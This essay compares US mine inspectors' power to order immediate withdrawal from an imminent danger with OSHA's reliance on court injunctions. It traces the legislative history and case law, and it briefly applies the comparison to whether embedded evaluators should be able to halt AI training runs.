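# Mine Inspectors' Closure Orders, OSHA's Court Injunctions, and Who Should Be Able to Stop Dangerous AI Work

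## Two agencies and two ways to stop dangerous work

Two agencies in the US Department of Labor inspect workplaces for safety. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, or Mine Act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most other workplaces under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, or OSH Act. Either agency can cite an employer who breaks a safety standard, set a deadline for fixing the problem and propose a fine. Their powers differ when a danger is too urgent for a deadline. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger, roughly a hazard that could well kill or badly hurt someone before it is fixed, immediately orders everybody out of the area. An OSHA inspector who finds one can only warn the people at risk and recommend that the Secretary of Labor, who heads the department,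 ask a federal court for an injunction, a judge's order to stop.

### A mine roof and a trench wall

A miner in a newly cut section of an underground coal mine, where nobody has yet bolted the roof, faces much the same hazard as a pipe layer at the bottom of an eight-foot trench in a city street with bare earth walls. In both places, unsupported rock or soil may come down in the next minute or not for a month. *Left in the Dust* (Gottlieb and Doroshow, 2026), a report for an advocacy group at New York Law School, lists roof falls among the leading causes of death and injury in underground coal mines. Work-Bites' *One Worker Dies Every 1 Hr 45 Min* describes a trench cave-in that killed a 63-year-old worker at Revoli Construction in Massachusetts in November 2025, more than 25 years after OSHA first cited the company for excavation violations.

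Under section 107(a) of the Mine Act, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger determines how far it extends and issues a withdrawal order, which requires the operator to get people out of that area and keep them out. The statute uses the word "shall", so an inspector who has made the finding has no discretion to let the shift finish. The order must be in writing, signed by the inspector, and include a detailed description of the danger and a description of the closed area. A few people may still go in, chiefly those needed to fix the problem. The operator can be legally required to start clearing the area within minutes of the inspector noticing the danger. Even after making repairs, the operator can't restart work there until an MSHA inspector determines that the danger and its cause are gone.

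The OSHA inspector at the trench has less authority. Under section 13 of the OSH Act, which the agency reproduces as OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the inspector tells the workers and the employer about the danger and that a recommendation for court action is going to the Secretary. A sensible contractor who hears this will pull the pipe layer out, but the warning doesn't compel anyone to act. Section 13 creates a legal duty to clear the trench only when a judge grants an order. That takes more than ten minutes, because the Secretary first has to agree to file, lawyers have to prepare a petition, and a judge has to read it.

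Courts also have a role in the mining system, but it comes later. If an operator defies a withdrawal order, the Secretary can sue in federal district court to enforce it. The judge is then enforcing an order that already binds the operator, whereas OSHA needs a judge to issue the order that stops work at the trench.

### What each agency covers and how often it visits

A power to stop work matters only where an inspector is present to use it. The two agencies differ in how often inspectors are present, so the gap between them is even wider in practice than in their statutes.

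MSHA regulates more than the word "mine" suggests. The *Federal Mine Safety & Health Act of 1977* (1977) includes any land from which people extract minerals in nonliquid form, plus the associated private roads, mills, tailings ponds and coal preparation plants. A gravel pit therefore counts as a mine, but an oil well doesn't, because it brings up a liquid with nobody underground. MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) lists 12,568 mines in 2025, only 886 of them coal mines, and 327,465 miners, including contractors. Twenty-eight miners died in mining accidents that year, compared with 248 in 1978, the agency's first year under the Act. These numbers alone don't show that the closure power caused the fall, because coal employment has also shrunk and miners in 1978 worked with different machines.

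Congress requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects about 20,000 of these mandatory inspections for 2026. Two visits to each of 12,568 mines would come to more than 25,000, but the projection is presumably lower because some pits and quarries run for only part of the year. The agency reports that it met its target of completing 100% of mandatory inspections in fiscal 2025, though for surface mines the percentage excludes trips on which the inspector found the site idle or could not get in. It also reports starting every investigation of a miner's imminent-danger complaint within a day of receiving it.

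The average coal mine had 224 hours of on-site inspection in 2025, while the average metal or nonmetal mine, a category that includes most quarries, had 21. An inspector is therefore much more likely to know the site and its managers well at a coal mine than at a gravel quarry.

It is hard to tell how many inspectors do this work. Congress funded 1,213 full-time posts in mine enforcement for 2026, and the administration has requested 1,167 for 2027. Not all of those posts belong to inspectors, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that funded posts may be vacant. The 2026 budget funds 1,635 full-time posts across the whole agency, but USAFacts puts its actual staff at 1,370 in May 2026, down 42.2% since 2012. The best guide to the number in the field may be the count from the 2025 government shutdown, when MSHA kept 879 people at work, mainly inspectors and other enforcement staff,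 according to Ogletree Deakins. That is roughly one for every 14 mines. Inspectors told Louisville Public Media (2025) that they could barely keep up with the mandatory visits, which they call "twos and fours".

OSHA shares the job of inspecting workplaces with states that run their own programs under its approval. Together they have 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 workplaces per inspector. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* takes these figures from the 2026 edition of *Death on the Job*, the annual report of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions. The AFL-CIO calculates that federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace in its jurisdiction once. The unions have an interest in a larger OSHA, but the agency's own plans also include few inspections for the number of sites it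 covers. The administration's 2026 budget proposal had OSHA carrying out 24,929 inspections in the fiscal year, according to the trade magazine ISHN, which is not many more than MSHA makes at a far smaller number of sites.

OSHA lost more than 180 federal inspectors in the year to September 2025, and its head, David Keeling, told Bloomberg Law that he wanted to start filling 180 vacancies (*Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*, 2026). In West Virginia, a coal state, federal inspectors must inspect each underground mine four times a year. The state's other workplaces, about 60,000 of them, share six federal OSHA inspectors, who would need 186 years to inspect them all, according to *Next OSHA Inspection* (2026), a post on the workplace-safety blog Confined Space.

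These averages overstate how rarely OSHA inspects dangerous workplaces. The agency gives priority to reports of imminent danger, deaths and complaints, and it targets hazardous industries, so a trenching contractor can expect a visit sooner than an accounting firm can. Still, OSHA inspectors typically don't know the workplaces they visit, and they often come because something has already gone wrong.

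Mine inspectors can close mines and also visit them often, so a comparison of accident rates between mines and other workplaces could not separate the effect of the power to close them from the effect of the visits. The power to issue withdrawal orders would do little for an agency that inspected each workplace only once a century.

### Two definitions of imminent danger

Both statutes use "imminent danger" as their test, and both describe it as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm. They differ on how soon the harm must be expected. Section 3(j) of the Mine Act covers harm that could be expected "before such condition or practice can be abated", which means before someone can correct it. Section 13(a) of the OSH Act covers harm that could be expected immediately, or before anyone can eliminate the danger "through the enforcement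 procedures otherwise provided by this Act".

The mining definition depends on how long a repair takes, while the OSHA definition depends on how long the ordinary legal process takes. Suppose a crew could shore the trench in two hours. Under the Mine Act's wording, the question would be whether the wall could be expected to give way within about that time. Under the OSH Act's wording, the question is whether it could be expected to give way before a citation gets it shored. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, the deadline for shoring the wall does not start to run until the case is over, which can take months.

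Read literally, the OSHA definition can cover slower dangers than the mining one, at least when the repair is quick. This is slightly odd, because OSHA inspectors have the weaker power. When a repair would take weeks, the mining definition can cover slower dangers too. Judges and agencies, however, have not simply followed the text when applying the two definitions.

Who applies the definition probably matters more. A mine inspector's own finding triggers the closure order, whereas an OSHA inspector's conclusion at a trench leads to a warning and a recommendation, and a judge then considers the question afresh. The drafting reflects this difference. Congress put the Mine Act's definition in the general list at the front of the statute, for everyone to use, but put the OSH Act's version in the sentence that gives district courts jurisdiction.

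Section 13 of the OSH Act also lets a court that closes a workplace allow people to stay if they are needed to keep a continuous process, such as a chemical line, ready to resume without a complete shutdown, or to shut it down in a safe and orderly way. The Mine Act has no exception for keeping production ready to restart. Its exceptions cover people needed to remove the danger, along with officials, miners' representatives and their consultants.

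Congress let mine inspectors act alone on imminent dangers but left a slower, more technical decision to the Secretary of Labor. Section 107(b) covers conditions that existing technology cannot fix and that are not yet an imminent danger but may become one if mining continues. For these conditions, the inspector issues only a notice. The Secretary then investigates, holds a public hearing if an interested party requests one, and decides whether to order people out.

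### The two procedures compared

The table covers imminent danger only. MSHA inspectors can also close areas for some lesser violations, under other sections of the Mine Act.

| | Mine Act, section 107(a) | OSH Act, section 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The MSHA inspector at the mine | A federal district judge, if the Secretary of Labor petitions |
| What someone must show | The inspector must find that an imminent danger exists | The Secretary must satisfy the judge that the danger meets section 13(a) and that the case meets the usual rules for injunctions |
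| When the order binds | As soon as the inspector issues it | When the judge grants it |
| How long it lasts | Until an inspector finds the danger and its causes gone, or until the Secretary, the Review Commission or a court lifts it | Up to five days for a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer; an injunction can last until the enforcement case ends |
| Who reviews it, and when | The Review Commission, after the fact, if the operator or the miners' representative applies within 30 days; then a court of appeals | The judge, before any order exists; then a court of appeals |

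The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission is an independent body that hears challenges to MSHA's citations and orders. It has about 60 employees and a budget of $18 million, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Commission must expedite challenges to imminent-danger orders, but neither it nor a court may suspend an order while a challenge is pending. An operator who is right that the roof is safe must therefore stay closed until he wins at a hearing or MSHA withdraws the order. Under the OSH Act, delay instead endangers the worker in the trench. The Act does provide an unusual remedy, letting employees at risk of injury sue to make the Secretary go to court if the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to do so.

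After-the-fact review also depends on the Commission having the three members it needs to decide cases, and a withdrawal order does not lapse if the Commission has too few. Confined Space (2026) reported in May that the White House had removed one commissioner, leaving exactly three, and that two of those had terms ending in August. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* expected operators to wait longer for decisions.

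Governments now face the same choice over AI as they decide what inspectors who work inside AI developers may do. These embedded evaluators are outside specialists with access like an employee's. One of them might see something alarming during a training run, the long computation on many chips that produces or improves a model. With a mine inspector's powers, the evaluator could halt the run, and the developer would argue afterwards. Under OSHA's arrangement, the evaluator would warn the people in the room and send a recommendation to someone with the authority to act, while the run continued. Mining offers decades of experience with the faster arrangement, but only for roofs, gas and machinery, which kill people in ways inspectors understand well. Nobody has a comparable record of training runs, and the hardest part of the question is how much of the mining case applies to them.

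## Why Congress gave closure power to mine inspectors but not to OSHA inspectors

The same Congress made both choices. The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which let federal inspectors clear any part of a coal mine where they found an imminent danger, became law on December 30, 1969. President Nixon signed the OSH Act, which leaves that decision to a judge, on December 29, 1970. One House committee, Education and Labor, worked on both bills, so a change of era or party control can't explain the difference. The way each law came about explains more. Coal inspectors got their power in stages from 1952 on, usually after an explosion, whereas OSHA's sponsors proposed the full power at once, over nearly every kind of business in the country, and dropped the proposal when business objected.

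### What each mine disaster added

Congress at first kept federal officials out of the running of mines. The 1910 law that created the Bureau of Mines, a research body in the Interior Department, expressly denied its employees any authority to inspect or supervise a mine. *Enforcement of Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Regulations* (McCulloch, 2019) traces the laws that followed. It dates from the mid-1970s, when McCulloch was an Interior Department trial lawyer. A 1941 Act let the Bureau inspect underground coal mines and publish its findings and recommendations, but owners remained free to ignore them.

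On March 25, 1947, an explosion in the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois killed 111 men. Federal inspectors had reported the dangerous coal dust there but had no power to do more. The state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, had also complained of the dust for years, and Illinois law let him close the mine. He reportedly held back because he expected the head of the state mines department to replace him with someone who would reopen it. If he was right, the power to close a mine was of little use to an inspector without his superiors' support. Congress responded that summer with a federal safety code that nobody could enforce and that lapsed after a year.

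Congress gave federal inspectors closure power only after another Illinois explosion, at West Frankfort in December 1951, killed 119 miners. The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 let them close all or part of a mine if they expected one of the disasters it listed: an explosion, a fire, a flood, or an accident to the cars or hoists that carried miners. The list did not cover loose roof that threatened a single miner. Inspectors could also close an area when an operator failed to abate a violation in reasonable time, but McCulloch reports that the Bureau rarely did so, and that an operator who made any effort could usually avoid closure. The Act exempted strip mines and mines with fewer than 15 miners.

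Two laws followed in 1966. The Federal Metal and Nonmetallic Mine Safety Act covered non-coal mines for the first time, but many of its standards were advisory and its enforcement was weak. The other amended the coal law to cover the small mines and to allow closure for certain violations that recurred through negligence. McCulloch identifies the closure provision as the forerunner of today's closure orders for unwarrantable failure, which means aggravated conduct beyond ordinary negligence.

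In 1968 Congress took up a stronger coal bill, partly because of publicity about black lung, the disease that miners get from breathing coal dust. The bill made little progress until November, when an explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The resulting *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969* required four inspections of underground coal mines a year, as today's Mine Act does. It also replaced the list of disasters with the broad definition of imminent danger that the Mine Act still uses. The drafters explained that this definition covered accidents to a single person, so the loose slab now counted as an imminent danger.

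The last of these laws, the Mine Act of 1977, followed two explosions, two days apart, at the Scotia mine in Kentucky in March 1976. They killed 26 men, including three federal inspectors who had gone in after the first blast. Four years earlier, a fire had killed 91 at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho, which was covered by the weaker non-coal law. The 1977 act put all mines under one statute and moved enforcement from the Interior Department to the Labor Department. It also added closure orders for mines with a "pattern of violations," a formal finding that serious violations keep recurring at a mine. OSHA had by then been going to court for seven years, but Congress gave mine inspectors more power to close mines instead of bringing them into line with OSHA's inspectors.

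### How OSHA's sponsors lost the power in 1970

President Lyndon Johnson sought a general workplace safety law in 1968 but failed to get one, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*. Three bills mattered in the second attempt. Unions backed a House bill by Dominick Daniels, a New Jersey Democrat. The Nixon administration supported a substitute by William Steiger, a Wisconsin Republican. The Senate worked from a bill by Harrison Williams, another New Jersey Democrat.

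| Bill | Who could stop work in an imminent danger | For how long | What happened to the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels, as the House committee approved it | An inspector | Up to five days; longer with a court order | Daniels offered to delete it, and the House then replaced his whole bill |
| Williams, as the Senate passed it | The Labor Department, if there was no time to get a court order | Up to 72 hours | A House-Senate conference dropped it |
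| Steiger | A federal judge, at the Secretary of Labor's request | Up to five days without notice to the employer; longer after a hearing | It became the basis of section 13 of the OSH Act |

Williams had first proposed an order with no fixed time limit. The Senate committee limited it to 72 hours and required a regional director of the Labor Department to agree. On the floor, senators added that before closing all or a substantial part of a plant, the department would have to notify the employer in writing and get the agreement of a Senate-confirmed official. The wording suggests that an inspector could still have stopped one machine, or cleared a small area of a site, without that official's agreement. The conference dropped the clause, so OSHA inspectors got neither this limited power nor the power to close a plant.

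In the House, Daniels dropped the shutdown power from his bill before anyone voted. On November 23, 1970, he told members he would amend the bill to rely entirely on the courts (Congressional Record, 1970). He said that business groups had "great fears" of abuse, but that there was "no documentation for this fear" and that 36 states and the District of Columbia already had such shutdown powers in their laws. When William Scherle, an Iowa Republican, asked why the amendments came so late, Daniels answered that he wanted a bill passed. Scherle accused him of panicking because the substitute was going to win.

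It won by 220 to 173 the next day, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 383* (1970). The House was mainly divided over whether the Secretary of Labor or an independent board should write safety standards. By then both sides proposed to leave imminent danger to judges, so the vote did not decide whether inspectors should have closure power. The Senate had voted on that power separately and narrowly rejected an amendment to remove it, according to Judge John Minor Wisdom's dissent in the Fifth Circuit appeals decision *Marshall v. Daniel Construction Company Inc* (1977).

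The conference committee dropped the 72-hour order, and the House approved the final text by 310 to 58, according to Voteview. Courts later explained the committee's decision using what members had said in the earlier debates and reports, so the conferees' own reasons are partly guesswork.

### What the opponents said, and how good their reasons were

Many members disliked letting one official order a closure alone. Senator Peter Dominick of Colorado complained that "one man, as an inspector" could telephone the regional office and shut a whole plant without any court findings or due process. *The Right of an Employee under OSHA to Refuse to Work* (Fluegel, 1979) quotes this and other speeches from the debates. In the House, Edwin Eshleman of Pennsylvania objected that the Daniels bill had neither an effective check on the inspector nor objective standards to support a five-day closure. William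 Randall of Missouri said that his constituents attacked the closure power most often in their letters. These serious concerns applied equally to the coal law that Congress had passed eleven months earlier.

Some opponents worried more about strikes. The Republican minority on the House committee predicted that the inspector would become "a pawn in labor disputes", because a union could get a plant closed by calling it unsafe. Their example was a jet-fuel refinery in Texas. Its workers walked out at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, and managers kept it running. The union complained to the Secretary of Labor that running the plant without a full crew was dangerous, although inspectors had already visited twice that year. The worry was reasonable, but the example shows a union asking the government for help, and Fluegel doesn't report that any official gave in.

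Members also debated the harm a wrongful closure could do to an employer. John Erlenborn, an Illinois Republican, wanted a judge involved in anything "as serious as closing down a man's plant". He argued that an employer closed by a court order would know where to seek relief and could ask for it the same day or the next. An inspector's order would probably keep him shut for the full five days. Daniels had tried to address this concern. His original bill allowed lawsuits for damages over orders that the Secretary issued arbitrarily, and his amendment would have had the court set aside a sum for any employer it was later found to have wrongly stopped.

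Participants in this debate also often exaggerated how much an inspector would close. The Daniels bill barred anyone's presence in "locations or under conditions" where the danger existed, except for people correcting it. That might cover all of a small workshop but only one press in a large factory. Coal operators made a similar complaint, but McCulloch points out that an order shuts a whole mine only when the danger affects the whole mine.

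Supporters of the court route insisted that it would cause little delay. Steiger told the House that federal judges "can be reached at any time of the day or night". Daniels, who had just adopted this position, thought an efficient Secretary could get an order within minutes rather than hours. Erlenborn expected a few hours. None of them gave an example, and a few hours is a long time for a worker to spend beside an unstable trench wall. The Senate's clause was based on the assumption that there would sometimes be no time to reach a judge. In his 1977 dissent in a case about a worker's right to refuse dangerous work, Wisdom similarly warned that help could come "tragically late" if the Act offered only its written procedures.

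William Hathaway, a Maine Democrat, thought the argument was over very little. He could find no penalty in the original Daniels bill for disobeying an inspector's order, so he said an employer could refuse it and the inspector would have to go to court anyway. The committee's chairman, Carl Perkins of Kentucky, agreed, but Steiger believed there was a penalty. Hathaway still wanted to keep the power because he expected most manufacturers to comply, which would spare the courts the work. If Hathaway read the bill correctly, Daniels gave up something much weaker than a mine inspector's closure order.

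John Dent of Pennsylvania brought up the mines. He recalled that opponents of the coal bill had said it would close every mine in the country, and said, "It never closed them down." He added that the Secretary could quickly countermand a foolish order from the field. Dent was right that the prediction had failed, but there had been little experience with the law to judge it by. The 1969 Act's enforcement provisions had been in force for less than eight months, and by his own account the Bureau of Mines had gone most of that year without a confirmed director.

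In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), which upheld a limited right to refuse dangerous work, the Supreme Court concluded that opponents had disliked giving officials closure power "without any judicial safeguards" and had feared for the government's neutrality between unions and management. That is a fair reading of what the opponents said, but it does not explain why the same concerns failed to stop the coal bill.

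### Four explanations for the difference

A mine accident can kill a hundred people in a minute, so someone on the spot has to be able to clear the mine. This is the usual explanation for the gap, and it fits the 1952 Act, whose closure power covered little except disasters. It fits the 1969 Act badly, because by then Congress had extended the power to dangers that threatened one miner, and a pipe layer in a trench faces such dangers too. But disasters did get mining bills passed. Daniels complained that legislatures had passed safety laws piecemeal, usually after a catastrophe in one especially hazardous industry. By his figures, work killed 55 Americans a day, so other jobs matched Farmington's death toll about every day and a half, but no single event forced Congress to act on them.

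A second explanation is that Congress could trust inspectors with one industry but not with millions of different workplaces. Steiger drew this contrast when he said that the coal and railroad safety laws each dealt with a specific area, while the new law would reach "every conceivable type of industry and business". He was arguing for an independent board to write standards, so applying his remark to closure power is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since he also objected to letting an inspector close "any industrial plant". Inspectors in the 36 states with shutdown powers also dealt with all sorts of workplaces, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is weak, though, because Dent told the House that only four or five states had respectable industrial safety laws and that four had no inspectors at all, so some of those powers may have existed only on paper.

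The strength of the miners' union is the least convincing of the four explanations. Organized labor wanted closure power in both laws but got it only in the coal law, and the union's leadership was not the main force behind that law. After Farmington, its president, Tony Boyle, publicly praised the mine's owner for cooperating on safety, and rank-and-file miners in West Virginia were the ones who struck over black lung the following winter. If fear of unions manipulating inspectors had decided the question, Congress should have been at least as reluctant to grant closure power in coal, where strikes were common and the union was strong.

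The argument from inspectors' knowledge is stronger. A mine inspector sees the same few hazards repeatedly, while a general inspector might visit a bakery on Monday and a foundry on Tuesday. But the members who attacked OSHA's inspectors in the House that day complained about the rules and did not compare the inspectors with mine inspectors. The Daniels bill put a general duty on employers to keep workplaces safe, and Erlenborn objected that an inspector could fault an employer who had followed every written standard. The coal law, by contrast, contained a long list of detailed safety standards. An inspector enforcing a specific rule about gas or roof supports looks less arbitrary than one enforcing a general duty to keep workplaces safe. This is probably the best version of the argument, but it is incomplete because a mine inspector can close an area for imminent danger even if the operator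 has broken no rule.

Political history accounts for the timing better than any of the four explanations. When Congress wrote the 1969 Act, federal inspectors had been able to close coal mines for 17 years and the industry was used to it, so Congress was deciding how far to extend an existing power. OSHA did not yet exist when Congress debated its inspectors' powers, and almost every employer in the country had reason to fear what those inspectors might do. This too is an inference, but it fits what Daniels said about why he gave way.

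Some of the OSH Act's wording also comes from mining law. The 1952 coal law referred to a disaster that would happen "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated". Section 13 of the OSH Act repeats that phrase almost word for word and adds a reference to the Act's ordinary enforcement procedures. Congress seems to have given OSHA the 1952 definition of imminent danger without the closure power that mine inspectors had under that law.

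### Later attempts to change the OSH Act

The most serious attempt to reverse the decision came in the early 1990s, when Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative William Ford sponsored the Comprehensive Occupational Safety and Health Reform Act. Among many other changes, it would have let OSHA act against an imminent danger without first getting a court order. Supporters could point to a September 1991 fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, that killed 25 people, many of them trapped behind locked doors. Employers opposed the bill, and Congress did not pass it despite the fire. Its chances disappeared when Republicans won both chambers in 1994.

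Democrats have since asked for less in the Protecting America's Workers Act, which they have introduced repeatedly since 2004 and which Congress has not passed either. The more recent versions would make employers fix serious hazards while they contest a citation. That would shorten the delay that makes an injunction necessary, but it would not let an inspector order anyone out of a trench.

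## How a mine inspector issues an imminent-danger order

An inspector can clear part of a mine by telling a foreman to do it, without first getting their own supervisor's agreement. MSHA's *Citation and Order Writing Handbook* (2025) calls this an "Oral 107(a) Order", after the section of the Mine Act that grants the power. The inspector gives the order on seeing the danger, records it in field notes as soon as practical and fills in the official form afterward.

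### From the finding to the written order

An inspector can issue an imminent-danger order during any inspection or investigation, whether it is a routine quarterly visit or a follow-up to a miner's complaint. Only people authorized by the Secretary of Labor can issue these orders. Some of MSHA's special investigators, who look into possible crimes and retaliation against miners, may lack that authorization. MSHA's *Program Policy Manual* requires an investigator without it who sees an imminent danger to contact a supervisor and the local field office immediately.

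The danger must still exist when the inspector gives the order. A roof fall that has already hurt someone does not justify an order unless more rock could come down. The inspector can issue an order even when no miner is under the bad roof, as long as miners would be exposed to it if work went on as usual.

The inspector then decides how far the danger extends. Section 107(a), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, refers only to areas of a mine, but the Review Commission also lets inspectors order a dangerous machine out of service. An order can therefore cover a single truck or more than a mile of tunnel.

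In practice, the inspector gives the order orally to whichever manager is nearby. The written version records that manager's full name and job title, the time and place of the oral order, and the reason for it. It must also include the sentence "This condition is an imminent danger." The inspector leaves blank the boxes for the violation, its seriousness and the operator's negligence, because the order isn't an accusation.

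Repair crews may work in the closed area. But if the danger is poisonous air, MSHA tells inspectors to admit only miners who have the right protective equipment and are working on the ventilation or other controls.

An inspector terminates (ends) the order after finding that both the danger and its cause are gone. If a crew pulls down a loose slab but leaves the roof around it without bolts, the immediate threat may have passed, but its cause remains. An inspector can also modify an order to let some work resume before everything is fixed. Vacating an order means canceling it because the inspector should not have issued it.

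### The citation that often comes with the order

An imminent danger can arise from natural causes, such as an unforeseeable crack in the rock, and the order is valid even if the operator did everything right. More often, somebody has broken a safety standard, and the inspector writes a separate citation for the violation. The citation has no deadline for repairs, because the order already keeps people out until the repairs are done. The inspector must close the citation before lifting the order.

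The operator loses working time under the order, but the order carries no fine of its own. The citation can carry a large one, partly because it is linked to the order. MSHA tells inspectors to mark the injury on such a citation as "Highly Likely". A lawyer writing in North American Mining describes a client's "astronomical" penalty for one violation at a mine with a good record. He was puzzled until he read that the violation had contributed to an imminent-danger order, issued five minutes earlier because a miner was standing on a haul truck without fall protection.

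MSHA also reviews every ordinary citation that contributed to an imminent-danger order to see whether someone broke the law knowingly or willfully. The district office has 30 days to do this. The review can lead to a criminal case or a fine for an individual manager, so an operator may have good reason to fight even an order that lasted only an hour.

### How judges defined "imminent"

The leading case began in March 1972, when an inspector found float coal dust, which is fine enough to hang in the air and explode, along about 7,200 feet of conveyor belts in a mine owned by the Freeman Coal Mining Company. He ordered everyone out. The 80 men at work stopped mining and began spreading rock dust, a powder that keeps coal dust from burning. The coal dust was lying still then, there was no dangerous concentration of methane and nothing was on fire. The company argued that Congress had meant the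 power for extreme situations, with a catastrophe "near or present".

The hearing judge agreed that this was only a violation, but an appeals board in the Interior Department, which then ran mine inspection, reinstated the order. A federal appeals court sided with the board. In *Freeman Coal Mining Company v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, Judge Pell (1974) pointed out that the 1969 coal law required an immediate withdrawal from an imminent danger. If the danger also had to be immediate, the accident would probably happen while the miners were leaving. The law also let repair crews stay, and few people would volunteer to do repairs during a catastrophe.

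The court adopted the board's test. Under that test, a danger is imminent if a reasonable person with a qualified inspector's education and experience would conclude that, if normal mining continued, a fatal or serious accident was at least as likely as not to happen before anyone removed the danger. The condition about normal mining matters a great deal because dust on the floor of an idle tunnel is fairly harmless, but running belts can throw it into the air and working machinery can ignite it.

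The test also relies on inspectors' shared knowledge of what kills miners. They have such knowledge about coal dust, and Freeman's mine had a known history of releasing methane. A judge deciding whether an AI evaluator had acted reasonably would have little such knowledge to go by.

A year later the same court upheld three more orders, issued in the fall of 1972 over loose coal and dust that was up to two feet deep in places. In one mine, the possible sources of a spark were a missing bolt on a vehicle's control panel and a damaged power cable. The Old Ben Coal Corporation argued that coal dust is everywhere in a coal mine and cannot by itself be an imminent danger. Perry (1975), in *Old Ben Coal Corporation v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, answered that an inspector should not have to wait for something to ignite the dust.

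Judge Perry also wrote that a court had to support an inspector's decision unless there was evidence that the inspector had abused his discretion or authority. His reason was that an inspector cares only about "the safety of life and limb", while an operator is mainly concerned with money. This is a rather weak argument for deference, since a well-meaning inspector can still misjudge a hazard. A better argument is that an inspector, unlike a judge, has to decide on the spot with whatever information is available.

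The "as likely as not" part of the test did not last. The Senate committee that worked on the 1977 Mine Act did not want inspectors weighing the percentage chance of an accident, so in *Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal Company* (1989) the Review Commission considered whether a hazard could cause serious harm "at any time" and held that inspectors need considerable discretion. The change makes sense for disasters. A pocket of gas with a one-in-ten chance of killing a whole crew would not have met the old test, yet nobody would want to leave the crew there. But "at any time" can also describe almost any hazard in a mine, and two years later the Commission had to clarify the phrase.

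### Three orders that operators challenged

In 1991 the Commission canceled two imminent-danger orders within about nine weeks. The earlier decision, *Wyoming Fuel Company* (copy on the legal research site Ezel), concerns the Golden Eagle coal mine in Colorado. On the morning of June 12, 1990, a foreman there measured more than 1.5 percent methane in a return entry, a tunnel that carries used air out of the mine. At that level, federal rules require the operator to withdraw people from the endangered area and cut the power. By the time the inspector, Don Jordan, arrived, the foreman had sent the miners out and marked the entrance off-limits, and a mechanic was on his way to shut off the power.

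Jordan took his own methane readings, which reached 1.8 percent. Methane explodes only at concentrations between 5 and 15 percent, but he issued an imminent-danger order at 8:10 a.m. and wrote on it that managers had already started to correct the problem. At the hearing he testified that 1.5 percent methane in a return was not in itself an imminent danger, but that he thought the rules required him to issue the order.

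The hearing judge also saw no imminent danger in the ordinary sense. He doubted that Jordan and a mine manager would have walked 1,400 feet along the tunnel if they had believed there was one. He still upheld the order, because he thought Congress had already decided that miners must leave at 1.5 percent. The Commission reversed him. It reasoned that the methane rule requires the operator to get people out, and that an operator who does so hasn't violated it. An inspector can use section 107(a) only after finding an imminent danger, and Jordan had not found one. His testimony suggested that MSHA had trained him to issue these orders automatically, so the agency was probably more at fault than he was.

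*MSHA v. Utah Power & Light* (1991) was a harder case for the Commission. The company's Cottonwood mine used two diesel scoops, 20-ton vehicles about 30 feet long, to haul supplies. The driver sat on one side and could see little on the other. In five years the scoops had been in about 15 accidents, many of them collisions with parked pickup trucks. None had caused an injury serious enough for the company to report.

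In May 1990 the local union's president wrote to the company about the danger, and the company began making changes. MSHA then received a complaint that the scoops were an imminent danger. An inspector visited, found that the company was dealing with the problems, and took no action. The MSHA district manager later told another inspector, Jerry Lemon, to take a "second look". In July, Lemon had a miner walk alongside a scoop, four feet away on the driver's blind side. The driver could not see the miner for about 24 feet. Lemon ordered both scoops out of the mine without citing any violation.

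A judge upheld the order because the scoops could kill someone at any time. The Commission explained that "at any time" meant "at any moment", not at some point in the future. An inspector must find that the hazard could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone "within a short period of time". Otherwise there would be little difference between an imminent danger and an ordinary serious violation, which an inspector normally sets a deadline for fixing. The Commission added that even an inspector acting in good faith abuses his discretion if he clears an area where there is no imminent threat.

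The Commission's main factual criticism was that Lemon's tests did not reproduce working conditions. In one test, he parked the scoop partway through a turn, with its blind side toward a pickup. A moving scoop would have finished the turn, and its driver would have seen the pickup. By July the company had also fitted brighter lights, banned parking in the haulage tunnels and required drivers to sound their horns at corners. Scoop drivers testified that they could work safely under these rules. This was reasonable evidence, but the rules had been in force for two months at most, so the lack of accidents in that time didn't prove much.

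The third order was upheld, but only by three votes to two. In May 2013 inspector Bryan Chaix visited a California sand and gravel mine run by Knife River Construction. He asked the driver of a scraper, a large earthmoving machine, to show that its brakes could hold it on a slope. The driver picked up about 70,000 pounds of clay and started down a grade of 12 to 14 percent. The scraper didn't stop until it reached the bottom, and after a brief stop there the driver went on toward a waste dump. Chaix told the foreman and the safety manager to take it out of service. They had left their radios in their truck and couldn't reach the driver, who finished his loop a few minutes later without knowing about the order.

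In *Secretary of Labor v. Knife River Construction* (2016), a Commission majority of Jordan, Cohen and Nakamura upheld the order. They asked whether Chaix had reasonably concluded, from what he knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, that there was an imminent danger. The test is objective, so a sincere belief alone would not have been enough. The majority thought it was sufficient that he had just watched a heavily loaded machine fail a brake test, and that it was heading for an area where he believed there were more slopes and an unfinished embankment.

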